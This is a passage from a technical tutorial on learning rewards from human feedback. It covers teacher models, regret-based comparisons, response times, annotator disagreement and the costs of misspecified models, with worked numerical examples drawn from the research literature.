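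The detour rules out a fragile lawn. Under the teaching assumption, the absence of a detour is just as informative, because a teacher with a sturdy lawn would have shown the detour. The paved route therefore rules out a sturdy lawn, although without the assumption it is consistent with either kind.

Milli and Dragan call the first kind of teacher literal and the second pedagogic. They describe the link between them as a recursion, which starts from a literal teacher. If the robot considers all rewards equally likely at first, each round has two steps:

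robot's belief in reward r after demonstration d ∝ probability that the current teacher shows d when the reward is r

next teacher's probability of showing d when the reward is r ∝ that robot's belief in r after d

Suppose the two routes now take equally long. A literal teacher with a sturdy lawn takes each route half the time, and one with a fragile lawn always takes the path. When the robot sees her on the path, it gives the sturdy lawn a probability of ½ / (½ + 1), or 1/3. A pedagogic teacher with a sturdy lawn chooses each route in proportion to the probability this robot would then give the sturdy lawn. That probability is 1 for the lawn route and 1/3 for the path, so she takes the path only a quarter of the time. A robot that expects this from her gives the sturdy lawn a probability of 1/5 after seeing the path. Repeating this reasoning lowers the probability to 1/7 and then further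 towards zero, because the robot's assumption about why she chose the path changes each time, even though the demonstration stays the same.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach this way in a 2016 experiment that Milli and Dragan reuse. Sixty people recruited online moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other was told that a learner would see their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus. The second group more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles, which a player who only wanted points had no reason to do.

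People can demonstrate in order to teach, at least when someone tells them about the learner and pays them for its success. But the owner of a garden robot may simply be driving it to the shed. If the robot assumes she is trying to teach it, it will infer too much from her choice of the paved route.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

A teacher who compares two clips of behaviour has to judge them by something. In the standard model, she adds up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a clip starts and where it leads, and propose that she judges it by its regret:

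regret(clip) = sum over its steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Here V*(s) is the best return achievable from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best achievable after taking action a there. Each term measures how much the teacher thinks the robot lost by that decision. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with negative regret in place of reward.

Suppose the robot is five steps from the shed and every step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the shed, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because each step away wastes a move and adds another to the way back. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that the teacher will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

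Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based comparisons determine the optimal policies. They assume that the teacher picks the clip with lower regret more than half the time, splits evenly when the regrets are equal, and compares every possible pair of clips of some fixed length infinitely often. Every combination of reward function and discount rate that fits her answers then has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof uses the fact that regret is never negative and equals zero only when every action in the clip is optimal. The clips she ranks highest therefore show which actions are optimal in each state.

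This result doesn't depend on the form of the teacher's noise, and it holds even if she is flawless. In the earlier choice between a five-minute path and a gate that might be closed, the robot couldn't tell which to try from a flawless teacher's ranking of the outcomes. If she judges by regret instead, the robot can tell from a single answer. She prefers a clip of the path, even to one in which the gate happened to be open, if the path is the better choice, and she prefers a clip of trying the gate, even when it was closed, if the gate is the better choice.

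Knox and colleagues find that comparisons of summed rewards can fail to determine the optimal policies in three situations. The first is when the teacher is flawless. The second is when trips can end after different numbers of steps, because adding a constant to every step's reward may then change the best policy. The constant cancels out of their comparisons, which use only clips of equal length. The third is when clips last a single step, because they reveal nothing about the discount rate. Skalse and colleagues reached a more favourable result for noisy comparisons of summed rewards, but they assumed a known discount rate and allowed comparisons between clips of different lengths, which reveal the constant.

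The regret model has a disadvantage for transfer. A teacher who judges decisions rates taking the muddy path the same way whether the wheels came out dirty or clean. Like demonstrations, her comparisons then can't rule out a redistribution of reward between those two outcomes, so they lose their advantage over demonstrations when mud becomes rarer.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules and rewards of their delivery game and then asked them to compare short clips. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. This means that the summed-reward model gave the answer a person chose an average probability (geometric mean) of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret is the better model here,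 but it leaves much of what people did unexplained.

With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, so the regret model's main benefit in this experiment was needing less feedback. However, participants had learnt the rewards in advance, and teachers can't judge regret accurately if they don't recognise good play.

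The game involved no chance, so its 1,812 preferences can't show whether people judge by regret, as the proof requires, or by the change in expected return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. The change in expected return is the sum of a clip's rewards, plus the value of its last state, minus the value of its first. It agrees with regret when every action has a certain outcome, so both models fit the preferences equally well. When chance plays a part, someone who judges by the change in expected return gives credit for luck, such as finding the gate open, and the proof no longer applies.

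Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried the opposite approach of making teachers fit the model. In one experiment they displayed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it, and in another they trained people to calculate one of these quantities. Both methods brought people's answers significantly closer to the intended model. The first is only a proof of concept, because displaying these numbers requires knowing the reward. Training is more practical, but when they tested people on a second game with different rewards, the training carried over for summed reward but not for regret, perhaps because learning both the regret calculation and a new game was tiring.

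The choice between these models matters less for most chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that current training mostly uses comparisons of single answers, for which the models are largely the same. They expect the difference to matter more when language models learn from longer sequences of decisions.

### How long the teacher takes to answer

A teacher who is nearly indifferent usually takes longer to choose. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices in psychology, turns this into a formula. The teacher gathers evidence until it clearly favours one option. The evidence starts at zero and moves at an average speed v, equal to the difference in reward, while random fluctuations push it up and down. She picks A when it reaches a threshold a, and B when it reaches −a. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response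 Time*, use the following results:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av), or a² when v = 0

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, so a more cautious teacher has a higher β. The second formula contains the new information. The table shows both for a = 1, in the model's units.

| Reward difference | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time |
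|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

After 100 answers on each of the last two pairs, the teacher has probably picked the better option every time, so we can't tell from her choices which difference is larger. But she takes twice as long to choose in one pair as in the other. Li and colleagues confirm that response times help most when preferences are strong and add little when they are weak.

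Response times also help with the unknown β. Choices alone reveal only the product of a and v. If we count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, then

average choice / average decision time = v/a.

The product and the ratio together determine v and β. Suppose the teacher picks A in 73% of comparisons. If she takes 0.23 units of time on average, then v = 0.99 and β = 1. If she takes 0.92 units, then v = 0.50 and β = 2.

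This works because the model equates the difference in reward with the speed at which evidence builds up. The robot's builder measures reward in minutes of delay and doesn't know how much a one-minute difference changes that speed. Asking the teacher about routes that differ only by a minute, as suggested earlier, could settle this if she treats all comparisons alike.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by fitting the drift-diffusion model to three datasets of human choices and then simulating a learner that had to find each person's favourite option in limited time. The learner consistently made fewer mistakes when it used response times. But the simulated people followed the model exactly, so the experiment measures how useful response times are when that assumption is true.

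The same approach may help when many people supply the comparisons. Suppose a third of them prefer answer A by 5 and the rest prefer B by 2. On average, A is ahead by 0.33. But with β = 1, only 41% of choices favour A, so fitting one Bradley–Terry model to them wrongly puts B ahead by 0.36, and more choices would only increase confidence in that result. The third who care most decide about twice as fast, so response times can show how strong their preference is.

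*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together recover the average preference, even if each person answers only once and nobody records who answered. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which it estimates from the response times. The paper tests it on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The estimated direction of the average preference had a similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement is small because choices alone already did well, but the method achieved it on data from real people, who followed the drift-diffusion model only roughly.

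*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise finds that response times let a learner adapt to new people's rewards when choices alone could not. However, it fixes the thresholds at ±½, which amounts to assuming β is 1. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) offers a method that also works with other models of how people decide.

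Echenique and colleagues say that standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times, although recording them would cost almost nothing. Interpreting response times may be harder. Someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading, so a slow choice may only mean that the answers were long. Li and colleagues also warn that online workers' attention varies. A worker who takes a break halfway through a question would look undecided.

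### What the teacher thinks happened out of sight

Every model so far assumes that the teacher knows what the robot did. Often she sees only part of it and fills in the rest. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and colleagues model a teacher who compares what she observes, o₁ and o₂, by the returns she expects given her beliefs about the hidden part:

P(o₁ over o₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(E[G | o₁] − E[G | o₂])))

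Here G is the return of the whole trip, and E averages over everything she thinks may have happened. The extra assumption is that the learner knows the probabilities in this average.

Suppose the teacher sees only the robot's arrival time. If it is three minutes late, she knows that it went round the flower bed. If it is on time, she thinks it crossed the bed with probability q and otherwise found a harmless gap. With β = 1, she prefers the late arrival 73% of the time. The learner can then infer that q times her penalty for crossing equals 3.99 minutes of delay. The penalty is 3.99 minutes if she is certain that an on-time robot crossed the bed, and 7.98 minutes if she thinks the chances are even. Without knowing q, the learner can't tell which penalty is right, however many arrivals she compares.

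Even a complete model of her beliefs may not be enough to determine some rewards. Her answers stay the same under any change to the returns that averages to zero under her beliefs, for everything she might observe. For example, she may think a robot that disappears behind the shed is equally likely to be waiting or turning round. Her comparisons would then be the same if waiting were one minute better and turning one minute worse. If the robot also waits where she can see it, her answers about those trips determine the value of waiting, provided waiting is worth the same in both places.

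People guess at what they can't see, but the probabilities behind their guesses are hard to specify. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore doesn't require an exact model of the teacher's beliefs, only one broad enough to cover them. A broader model is more likely to include the teacher's actual beliefs, but it can leave more rewards in the consistent set.

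### Restricting the reward instead

Papers on reward learning often combine assumptions about the teacher with assumptions about what she could want. Li and colleagues, for example, assume both the drift-diffusion model and a reward of the form

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d,

where the φ's are known features of an option, such as its price, and the w's are unknown weights. The guarantee that Echenique and colleagues give for comparisons of many different options makes the same assumption about each person's reward.

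A restriction on the reward rules out some reward functions before the learner has seen any data. In the town with 100 junctions and three turns at each, a reward with five features has five unknown weights instead of 300 unknown numbers, whoever the driver is. A model of the teacher rules out rewards only once the teacher acts, because it determines which rewards are inconsistent with her behaviour.

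These assumptions also fail for different reasons. If the teacher cares about noise but noise is not among the features, the robot cannot recover her reward even with a perfect model of how she chooses. If the features are complete but β is wrong, the robot knows what she cares about but misjudges how much those things matter to her.

Restricting the reward can also remove ambiguity that a teacher model leaves. For instance, if the reward must be a weighted sum of features, potential shaping remains a source of ambiguity only if the shaped reward is also a weighted sum of those features. The assumption that the driver doesn't mind traffic fixed the value of the view in the same way.

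## What a wrong assumption about the teacher costs

With little data, the estimate of the reward is uncertain, and the builder can see this from the wide confidence interval. A false model of the teacher can produce a narrow interval around a wrong estimate. More data of the same kind then narrow the interval further without bringing the estimate closer to the true reward.

### Why more data do not help

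Most methods pick the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. As data accumulate, the estimate settles on the reward r that minimises

average of −log P_r(choice),

where P_r(choice) is the probability of a choice if the reward is r and the teacher model is true, and the average is over what the teacher really does. If the model is true, no reward fits better than the true one. If it is false, a wrong reward may fit better, and the learner converges on that.

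Suppose a company wants to know which of two chatbot answers its annotators, the people it pays to compare answers, like better. 70% of them prefer A by 1, and 30% prefer B by 4. B is therefore better on average, by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, so those in the first group pick A 73.1% of the time and those in the second 1.8% of the time. Overall, the share of comparisons that A wins is

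0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 51.7%.

The company fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons, as if a single person had made them. This gives A an advantage of ln(0.517/0.483), or 0.07. The table shows the 95% interval around this estimate if A keeps winning at the same rate.

| Comparisons | 95% interval for A's advantage (true average: −0.5) |
|---|---|
| 30 | −0.65 to 0.78 |
| 100 | −0.32 to 0.46 |
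| 1,000 | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| 3,300 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

After about 50 comparisons, the interval no longer contains the true value. After about 3,300, it also excludes zero, so anyone running a standard statistical test would conclude that A is the better answer. The fitted model reproduces the 51.7% exactly, so these data show no sign of a problem.

The error arises because the strength of a preference has only a weak effect on choices. The second group cares four times as much as the first, but its choices are only about twice as far from an even split. The company has assumed there is only one annotator, and one annotator with β = 1 and an advantage of 0.07 for A would have produced the same data.

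### Treating many teachers as one

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data the reward model receives. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator followed. The instruction matters because a well-known dataset from Anthropic mixes comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness.

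They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks the options by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting:

Borda count of a = average, over all options b, of P(a over b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any value to any option. With two options, the Borda count favours the one that wins more often. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that people make no mistakes once we know the context. In that case, A would win 70% of the company's comparisons and the estimate would be 0.85, even further from the truth than 0.07.

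Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the grant to afford college.

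The Borda count also makes the ranking of two answers depend on which other answers the company includes. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, so without C the model scores A higher. With C included, A wins 60% against each of the others, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The model now scores B highest, although nobody has changed their mind and C is nobody's favourite. The first group could put A back on top by pretending to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have such an incentive to misreport their preferences.

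Pooling is safer when teachers mostly agree. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) study teachers who each behave optimally for their own reward. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, and each teacher's weights are a shared set of weights plus random noise. The learner pools the demonstrations and finds a policy that matches their average features, such as the average time spent on the lawn.

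They prove that, with enough teachers, this policy does about as well by the shared reward as a teacher picked at random. If the noise is small, a random teacher does almost as well as possible. The number of teachers that guarantees a return within ε of the random teacher's, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²),

where d is the number of features. For 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 27 million, so the formula is more useful for showing that pooling works than for planning a study.

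The remaining gap between the random teacher and the best policy may never close. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a case with three options in which a third of the teachers choose each one, although one option is better than the others under the shared reward. A different shared reward, under which another option is best, would produce the same split. Even unlimited demonstrations can't show which reward is true, so no algorithm is guaranteed to beat a random teacher.

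Modelling disagreement among teachers can help when the data identify the best option. In simulations with 500 teachers and three options, an algorithm that knew the form of the noise usually found the best option, even in many cases where most teachers chose something else. The company's annotators disagree widely, with preferences that have a standard deviation of 2.3 around an average of only 0.5.

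### Which errors each model tolerates

Some false models of the teacher still lead to a good policy. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify exactly which errors the three common teacher models tolerate. Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the rule the teacher follows. If her reward is R, unlimited data reveal g(R), and the learner converges on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f tolerates g if R′ is always interchangeable with R for the intended use. The table covers two uses, finding an optimal policy and ranking all policies, when the learner uses the correct dynamics and discount rate.

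| Assumed teacher | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, taking every optimal action | None | None (the ranking is out of reach even if the model is true) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the teacher takes the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Entropy-regularised expert | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

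The result for an optimal teacher follows almost directly from the definition. As with the driver who took both roads, the learner infers the wrong set of best actions if the teacher makes a single mistake or never takes one of two equally good routes.

If a learner assumes its teacher is Boltzmann-rational, it identifies the best action by how often she takes it, so occasional mistakes do no harm. The exact condition is that she takes every action some of the time and takes the best action in each state more often than any other. If several actions are equally good, she must take them equally often.

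In the earlier flower bed example, going round is best, waiting for the gardener is nearly as good and driving over the flowers is terrible. Suppose the teacher is impatient, so when she makes a mistake, she usually drives over the flowers. She goes round on 70% of trips, waits on 10% and drives over the flowers on 20%. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that waiting is 1.95 worse than going round, and driving over the flowers only 1.25 worse. It correctly ranks going round first but puts the other two options in the wrong order, so the robot drives over the flowers if it can't go round.

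A wrong β only rescales the reward, so it does not cause this problem as long as the teacher has the same β in every state. If she is careful near the flower bed but careless in the street, the learner can misjudge how the differences in one place compare with those in the other.

An entropy-regularised expert can break even the weaker condition. Suppose the robot can enter the shed, which ends the trip and is worth 0.5, or drive onto the lawn, where it can end the trip by any of three paths worth nothing. Entering the shed is better, but the expert also values randomness. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1 on randomness, the choice of three paths adds 0.9 × ln 3, or 0.99, to the value of the lawn, so she chooses the lawn 62% of the time. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the lawn is better. The Boltzmann and entropy-regularised models make the same predictions for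 a single choice, but differ when an action affects how many options come later.

These theorems show that a model which extracts more from the data isn't always more fragile. The Boltzmann model tolerates many errors and the optimality model tolerates none, even though the Boltzmann model determines much more about the reward. This is consistent with Manski's law because neither assumption implies the other. How robust a conclusion is depends on which feature of the data it relies on. The optimality model relies on whether an action ever occurs, so one slip can change the answer. The Boltzmann model's choice of the best action depends only on which action is most common. Its extra information about how much worse the other actions are depends on the exact frequencies and is the part most likely to be wrong.

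### Mistakes about time and the environment

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics. Suppose the robot can deliver a small parcel now, which is worth 6, or a large one in ten steps, which is worth 9. The teacher discounts at 0.95 per step, so the large parcel is worth 9 × 0.95¹⁰, or 5.4, to her now. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she delivers the small one 65% of the time. A learner that is given the small parcel's value but assumes a discount rate of 0.9 infers from her choices that the large one is worth 15.5. When the robot later plans with the correct rate of 0.95, it values the large parcel at 9.3 now and always waits for it.

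The two errors cancel if the robot also plans with the wrong discount rate. At a rate of 0.9, a parcel worth 15.5 in ten steps is worth 5.4 now, so the robot delivers the small parcel, as the teacher prefers. Errors in the assumed dynamics also cancel if the robot plans with the same dynamics in the environment where it learnt the reward. But then the robot only copies the teacher's most common action, which it could have done without learning a reward. The error reappears when somebody corrects the discount rate or moves the robot to a different environment.

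Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount rate surprising, since researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. But their theorem is strict, because it requires the learnt reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one for every reward the teacher might have. They expect nearly correct rates to give similar policies, but do not prove it. In the parcel example, a learner that assumed a rate of 0.94 would infer a value of 10.0 and still choose the small parcel, though only just. Restricting the reward can also help. If the learner knows that only one kind of step has any reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are optimal.

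Teachers may also plan badly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated teachers with several kinds of irrationality, and compared a learner that knew which kind each teacher had with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The false assumption harmed the learner far more than the kind of irrationality did. In one example, a teacher who looks no more than four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. The learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse.

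In a 2017 essay, *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans described a student with a long-term plan, who studies every night to do well in a test. If the test is 60 nights away and the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.9 per night, the test has only 0.2% of its full weight on the first night, so the learner will probably conclude that she enjoys studying.

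They also warned that errors in the model matter more when the learner has to explain a long sequence of actions. Suppose the learner considers two explanations. Either the student cares about the test and studies with probability 0.99 each night, or she doesn't care and studies with probability 0.5. She studies on 50 of the 60 nights. Most people would say that she cares, but the learner finds the second explanation about 140 times as likely, because the first gives each missed night a probability of only 1%.

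### Whether a small error in the model stays small

Every realistic teacher model is somewhat wrong, so a builder needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic answer for the worst case and a more hopeful one for ordinary cases. They measure the error in the model by its KL divergence from the teacher's behaviour. This is the average of

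log(probability that the teacher takes an action / probability that the model gives to it)

over the actions she takes. It is zero only if the model is exact.

Their worst case concerns continuous actions, such as turning a dial to any point between 0 and 1. For any model, any dataset and any ε above zero, they construct a teacher whose behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half its largest possible value. The error can therefore grow without limit only if the learner puts no limit on the parameter values it considers.

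In their example, the reward has one unknown parameter θ between 0 and 1. High settings of the dial are better when θ is high, and low settings are better when it is low. The learner sees a single action, the setting 1, and infers that θ is close to 1, but it is actually close to 0. The learner is wrong because this teacher greatly overvalues a tiny range of settings around 1 when θ is below 0.001. The range is so narrow that she rarely chooses a setting in it. Her behaviour therefore almost matches the learner's model of her, even though no other setting is more likely than 1. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the actions in the dataset.

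Their hopeful result requires the teacher and the model to be "strongly log-concave". This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the second average is over the states the teacher visits. The squared error is thus at most proportional to the error in the model. The error itself falls more slowly, since a model with a quarter of the divergence only halves the limit on it.

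The condition rules out actions that become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. Such actions exist even in simple environments. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-square grid where going up is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not from 4 to 6. The limit also becomes loose when choices are nearly certain. For a single Bradley–Terry comparison with β = 1, the factor 2/c is 19 if the reward difference can be as large as 2, and 301 if it can be as large as 5.

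Hong and colleagues derive similar limits for particular errors, such as a wrong discount rate:

KL divergence ≤ 2 |A| R_max × |difference in rates| / ((1 − assumed rate)(1 − true rate)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and rates of 0.9 and 0.95, the limit is 80, which is far too high to be reassuring. This result doesn't contradict the theorem that no common model tolerates a wrong discount rate. That theorem relies on potential shaping, a source of ambiguity, while Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would identify the reward uniquely.

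In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the error in the learned reward shrank steadily as the model of the teacher improved. Some of the simulated teachers underestimated how often their moves would go astray, some were short-sighted, and some were still learning the task. The researchers also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then used mixtures of this policy and a near-optimal one as teacher models. The larger the imitation policy's share of the mixture, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

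This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter and improved the model in a particularly convenient way, by mixing in the players' real behaviour. The annotator example shows that a small divergence can still matter. At the true average of −0.5, the company's model has a KL divergence of 0.04, so it gives the annotators' choices about 4% less probability on average than an exact model would. The resulting error of 0.57 in the reward is enough to favour the wrong answer.

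Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic in a 2024 article, which measures the error in the reward by STARC distance. They conclude that no error in the model is small enough to be safe for every possible reward. Their theorem on small perturbations of behaviour relies on rewards close to zero. Suppose going round the flower bed is worth 0.01 minutes more to the teacher than crossing it. With β = 1, she goes round on 50.25% of trips. If it were worth 0.01 minutes less, she would go round on 49.75%. A change of half a percentage point in her behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference, and the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1. With smaller rewards, the change in behaviour can be as small as we like while the distance stays at 1.

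The two results differ mainly in how they measure the error. Hong and colleagues compare parameter values, so 0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same, while under STARC they are opposites. If the teacher really is almost indifferent, comparing parameter values seems more sensible, because she loses only a hundredth of a minute from a wrong choice. But she would also go round on 50.25% of trips if she valued going round at 10 minutes and had a β of 0.001. She would then lose 10 minutes each time if her preference were reversed.

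Rewards close to zero can also appear when people with strong preferences disagree. The company's annotators chose A in 51.7% of comparisons, although few of them were nearly indifferent. So a builder should be suspicious of a weak average preference, even when a very large sample makes it statistically significant.

### Options the teacher did not have

A learner with a good model of how the teacher chooses can still be misled if it is wrong about which options she was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in bright packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

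Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing option c is

exp(β × reward of c) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all available options,

so a wrong list of options changes the denominator. In the worst case, the learner can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the garden robot's teacher thinks that every route crosses at least one flower bed. She chooses a route across one bed over a route across two. The robot knows nothing about the second route, and thinks she could have crossed no beds, half a bed or one bed. It considers it equally likely that she values each crossing at −2 or at +2, with β = 1. With the right list of options, the robot would be 88% sure that she dislikes crossing flower beds. With the wrong list, it is 88% sure that she likes it.

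Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grids with randomly generated lists of options. They measured regret as how much less return the robot earned than a robot that knew the right list.

| Which options the robot considers | Is the best option available to the teacher? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and some others | Yes | −0.04 |
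| Some of hers and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and some others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of hers and some others | No | 2.059 |

Only the last combination allows the teacher's choice to be the worst option on the robot's list, as in the flower bed example. Its largest regret was 24.7, compared with 1.6 for the combination above it. The median regret was zero in every row, so these errors usually made no difference, though they occasionally caused very large regret.

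The first two figures are mirror images because swapping the teacher's list with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret, provided the teacher would make the same choice from either list. If both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is therefore zero. In some cases the false list helps by making the robot more confident in a reward that happens to be right.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because this makes the worst combination less likely. A long list also has risks, as in the peanut example. In another of their tests, the simulated teacher considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that avoided both the goal and a patch of lava was better. The robot's list included that better route, so it took her trip through the lava as a sign of what she wanted. The robot's regret was 0.67.

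### A model that predicts better can infer worse

A builder might hope to avoid these problems by choosing the teacher model that best predicts people's behaviour. Milli and Dragan found that this does not always work. They compared a literal robot, which assumes the teacher is only pursuing her own reward, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes she is trying to teach. In theory, the four combinations of teacher and robot rank as follows, from best to worst:

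1. pedagogic teacher, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic teacher, literal robot
3. literal teacher, literal robot
4. literal teacher, pedagogic robot

Each robot performs as well as possible with the teacher it assumes, which proves the order of the first two combinations and of the last two. The second combination is at least as good as the third because both use the literal robot, and a pedagogic teacher adapts to it. Mistaking a literal teacher for a pedagogic one is therefore never better, and usually worse, than the opposite mistake.

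The results with real people supported this last prediction but not the whole ranking. On Ho and colleagues' demonstrations from the grids of coloured tiles, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who played only for their own points than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the people who were teaching, although this difference was not statistically significant. This happened even though the pedagogic model predicted those people's behaviour better and used the settings that earlier researchers had found to match the data best.

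Part of the explanation may be that not everyone who was asked to teach did so. The pedagogic model described only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still the more accurate, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the pedagogic robot a mixed model, which predicted people's actions much better, did not improve its inferences.

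Milli and Dragan also prove that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference. To illustrate, suppose nine lawn owners each give one demonstration. Of the three with sturdy lawns, two cross the lawn and one takes the path. Of the six with fragile lawns, two take the path and four make a wide detour. One model matches these frequencies exactly, so it gives the path a probability of one third for either kind of owner. A second model is the same for sturdy lawns but wrongly gives owners of fragile lawns a two-thirds chance of taking the path. The first model makes the nine demonstrations four times as probable as the second does.

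But the robot has to infer the kind of lawn from the demonstration. Crossings and detours reveal it under either model, so only the three trips along the path affect the comparison. Suppose the robot starts out considering both kinds of lawn equally likely. Under the first model, it still does after each of these trips, so the probability it gives to all three correct answers is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Under the second model, it gives a fragile lawn a probability of 2/3 after each trip. The lawn is fragile in two of the three cases, so the probability rises to 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148.

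The less accurate model does better because its error offsets the robot's false assumption that the two kinds of lawn are equally common. In these data, fragile lawns are twice as common as sturdy ones. If the robot used the correct frequencies, the first model would do as well as the second does now. Correcting one false assumption can therefore make the inferred reward worse if another remains.

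## Testing or learning the model of the teacher

A builder who doubts the teacher model can use some of the teacher's time to find out how the teacher makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner that assumes nothing about the teacher cannot learn both her reward and her way of choosing from the same behaviour, however many environments it observes.

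### Why behaviour alone is not enough

They describe a person by two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, mistakes and biases, so it is a teacher model that the learner doesn't know in advance. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if

p(R) = π.

Suppose the learner already knows the teacher's policy π perfectly. It can predict her next action in any situation, so watching her longer would teach it nothing. The theorem states that every possible reward function still has a compatible planner. To prove it, we choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives.

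Three extreme pairs of teacher model and reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, show how little can be inferred from the teacher's behaviour alone. Suppose the garden robot's teacher always sends it round the flower bed.

| Explanation | Her reward | Her planner | What a robot serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest reward | Copy her |
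| Perfect minimiser | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Anything except what she does |
| No reward | 0 for everything | Follows her habits whatever the reward | Anything |

All three predict her trips exactly. New environments don't help here, because the planner may react to a jammed gate in any way. They helped in the earlier jamming gate example because the planner was known. The reward of zero everywhere, which a noisy teacher model ruled out, is possible again.

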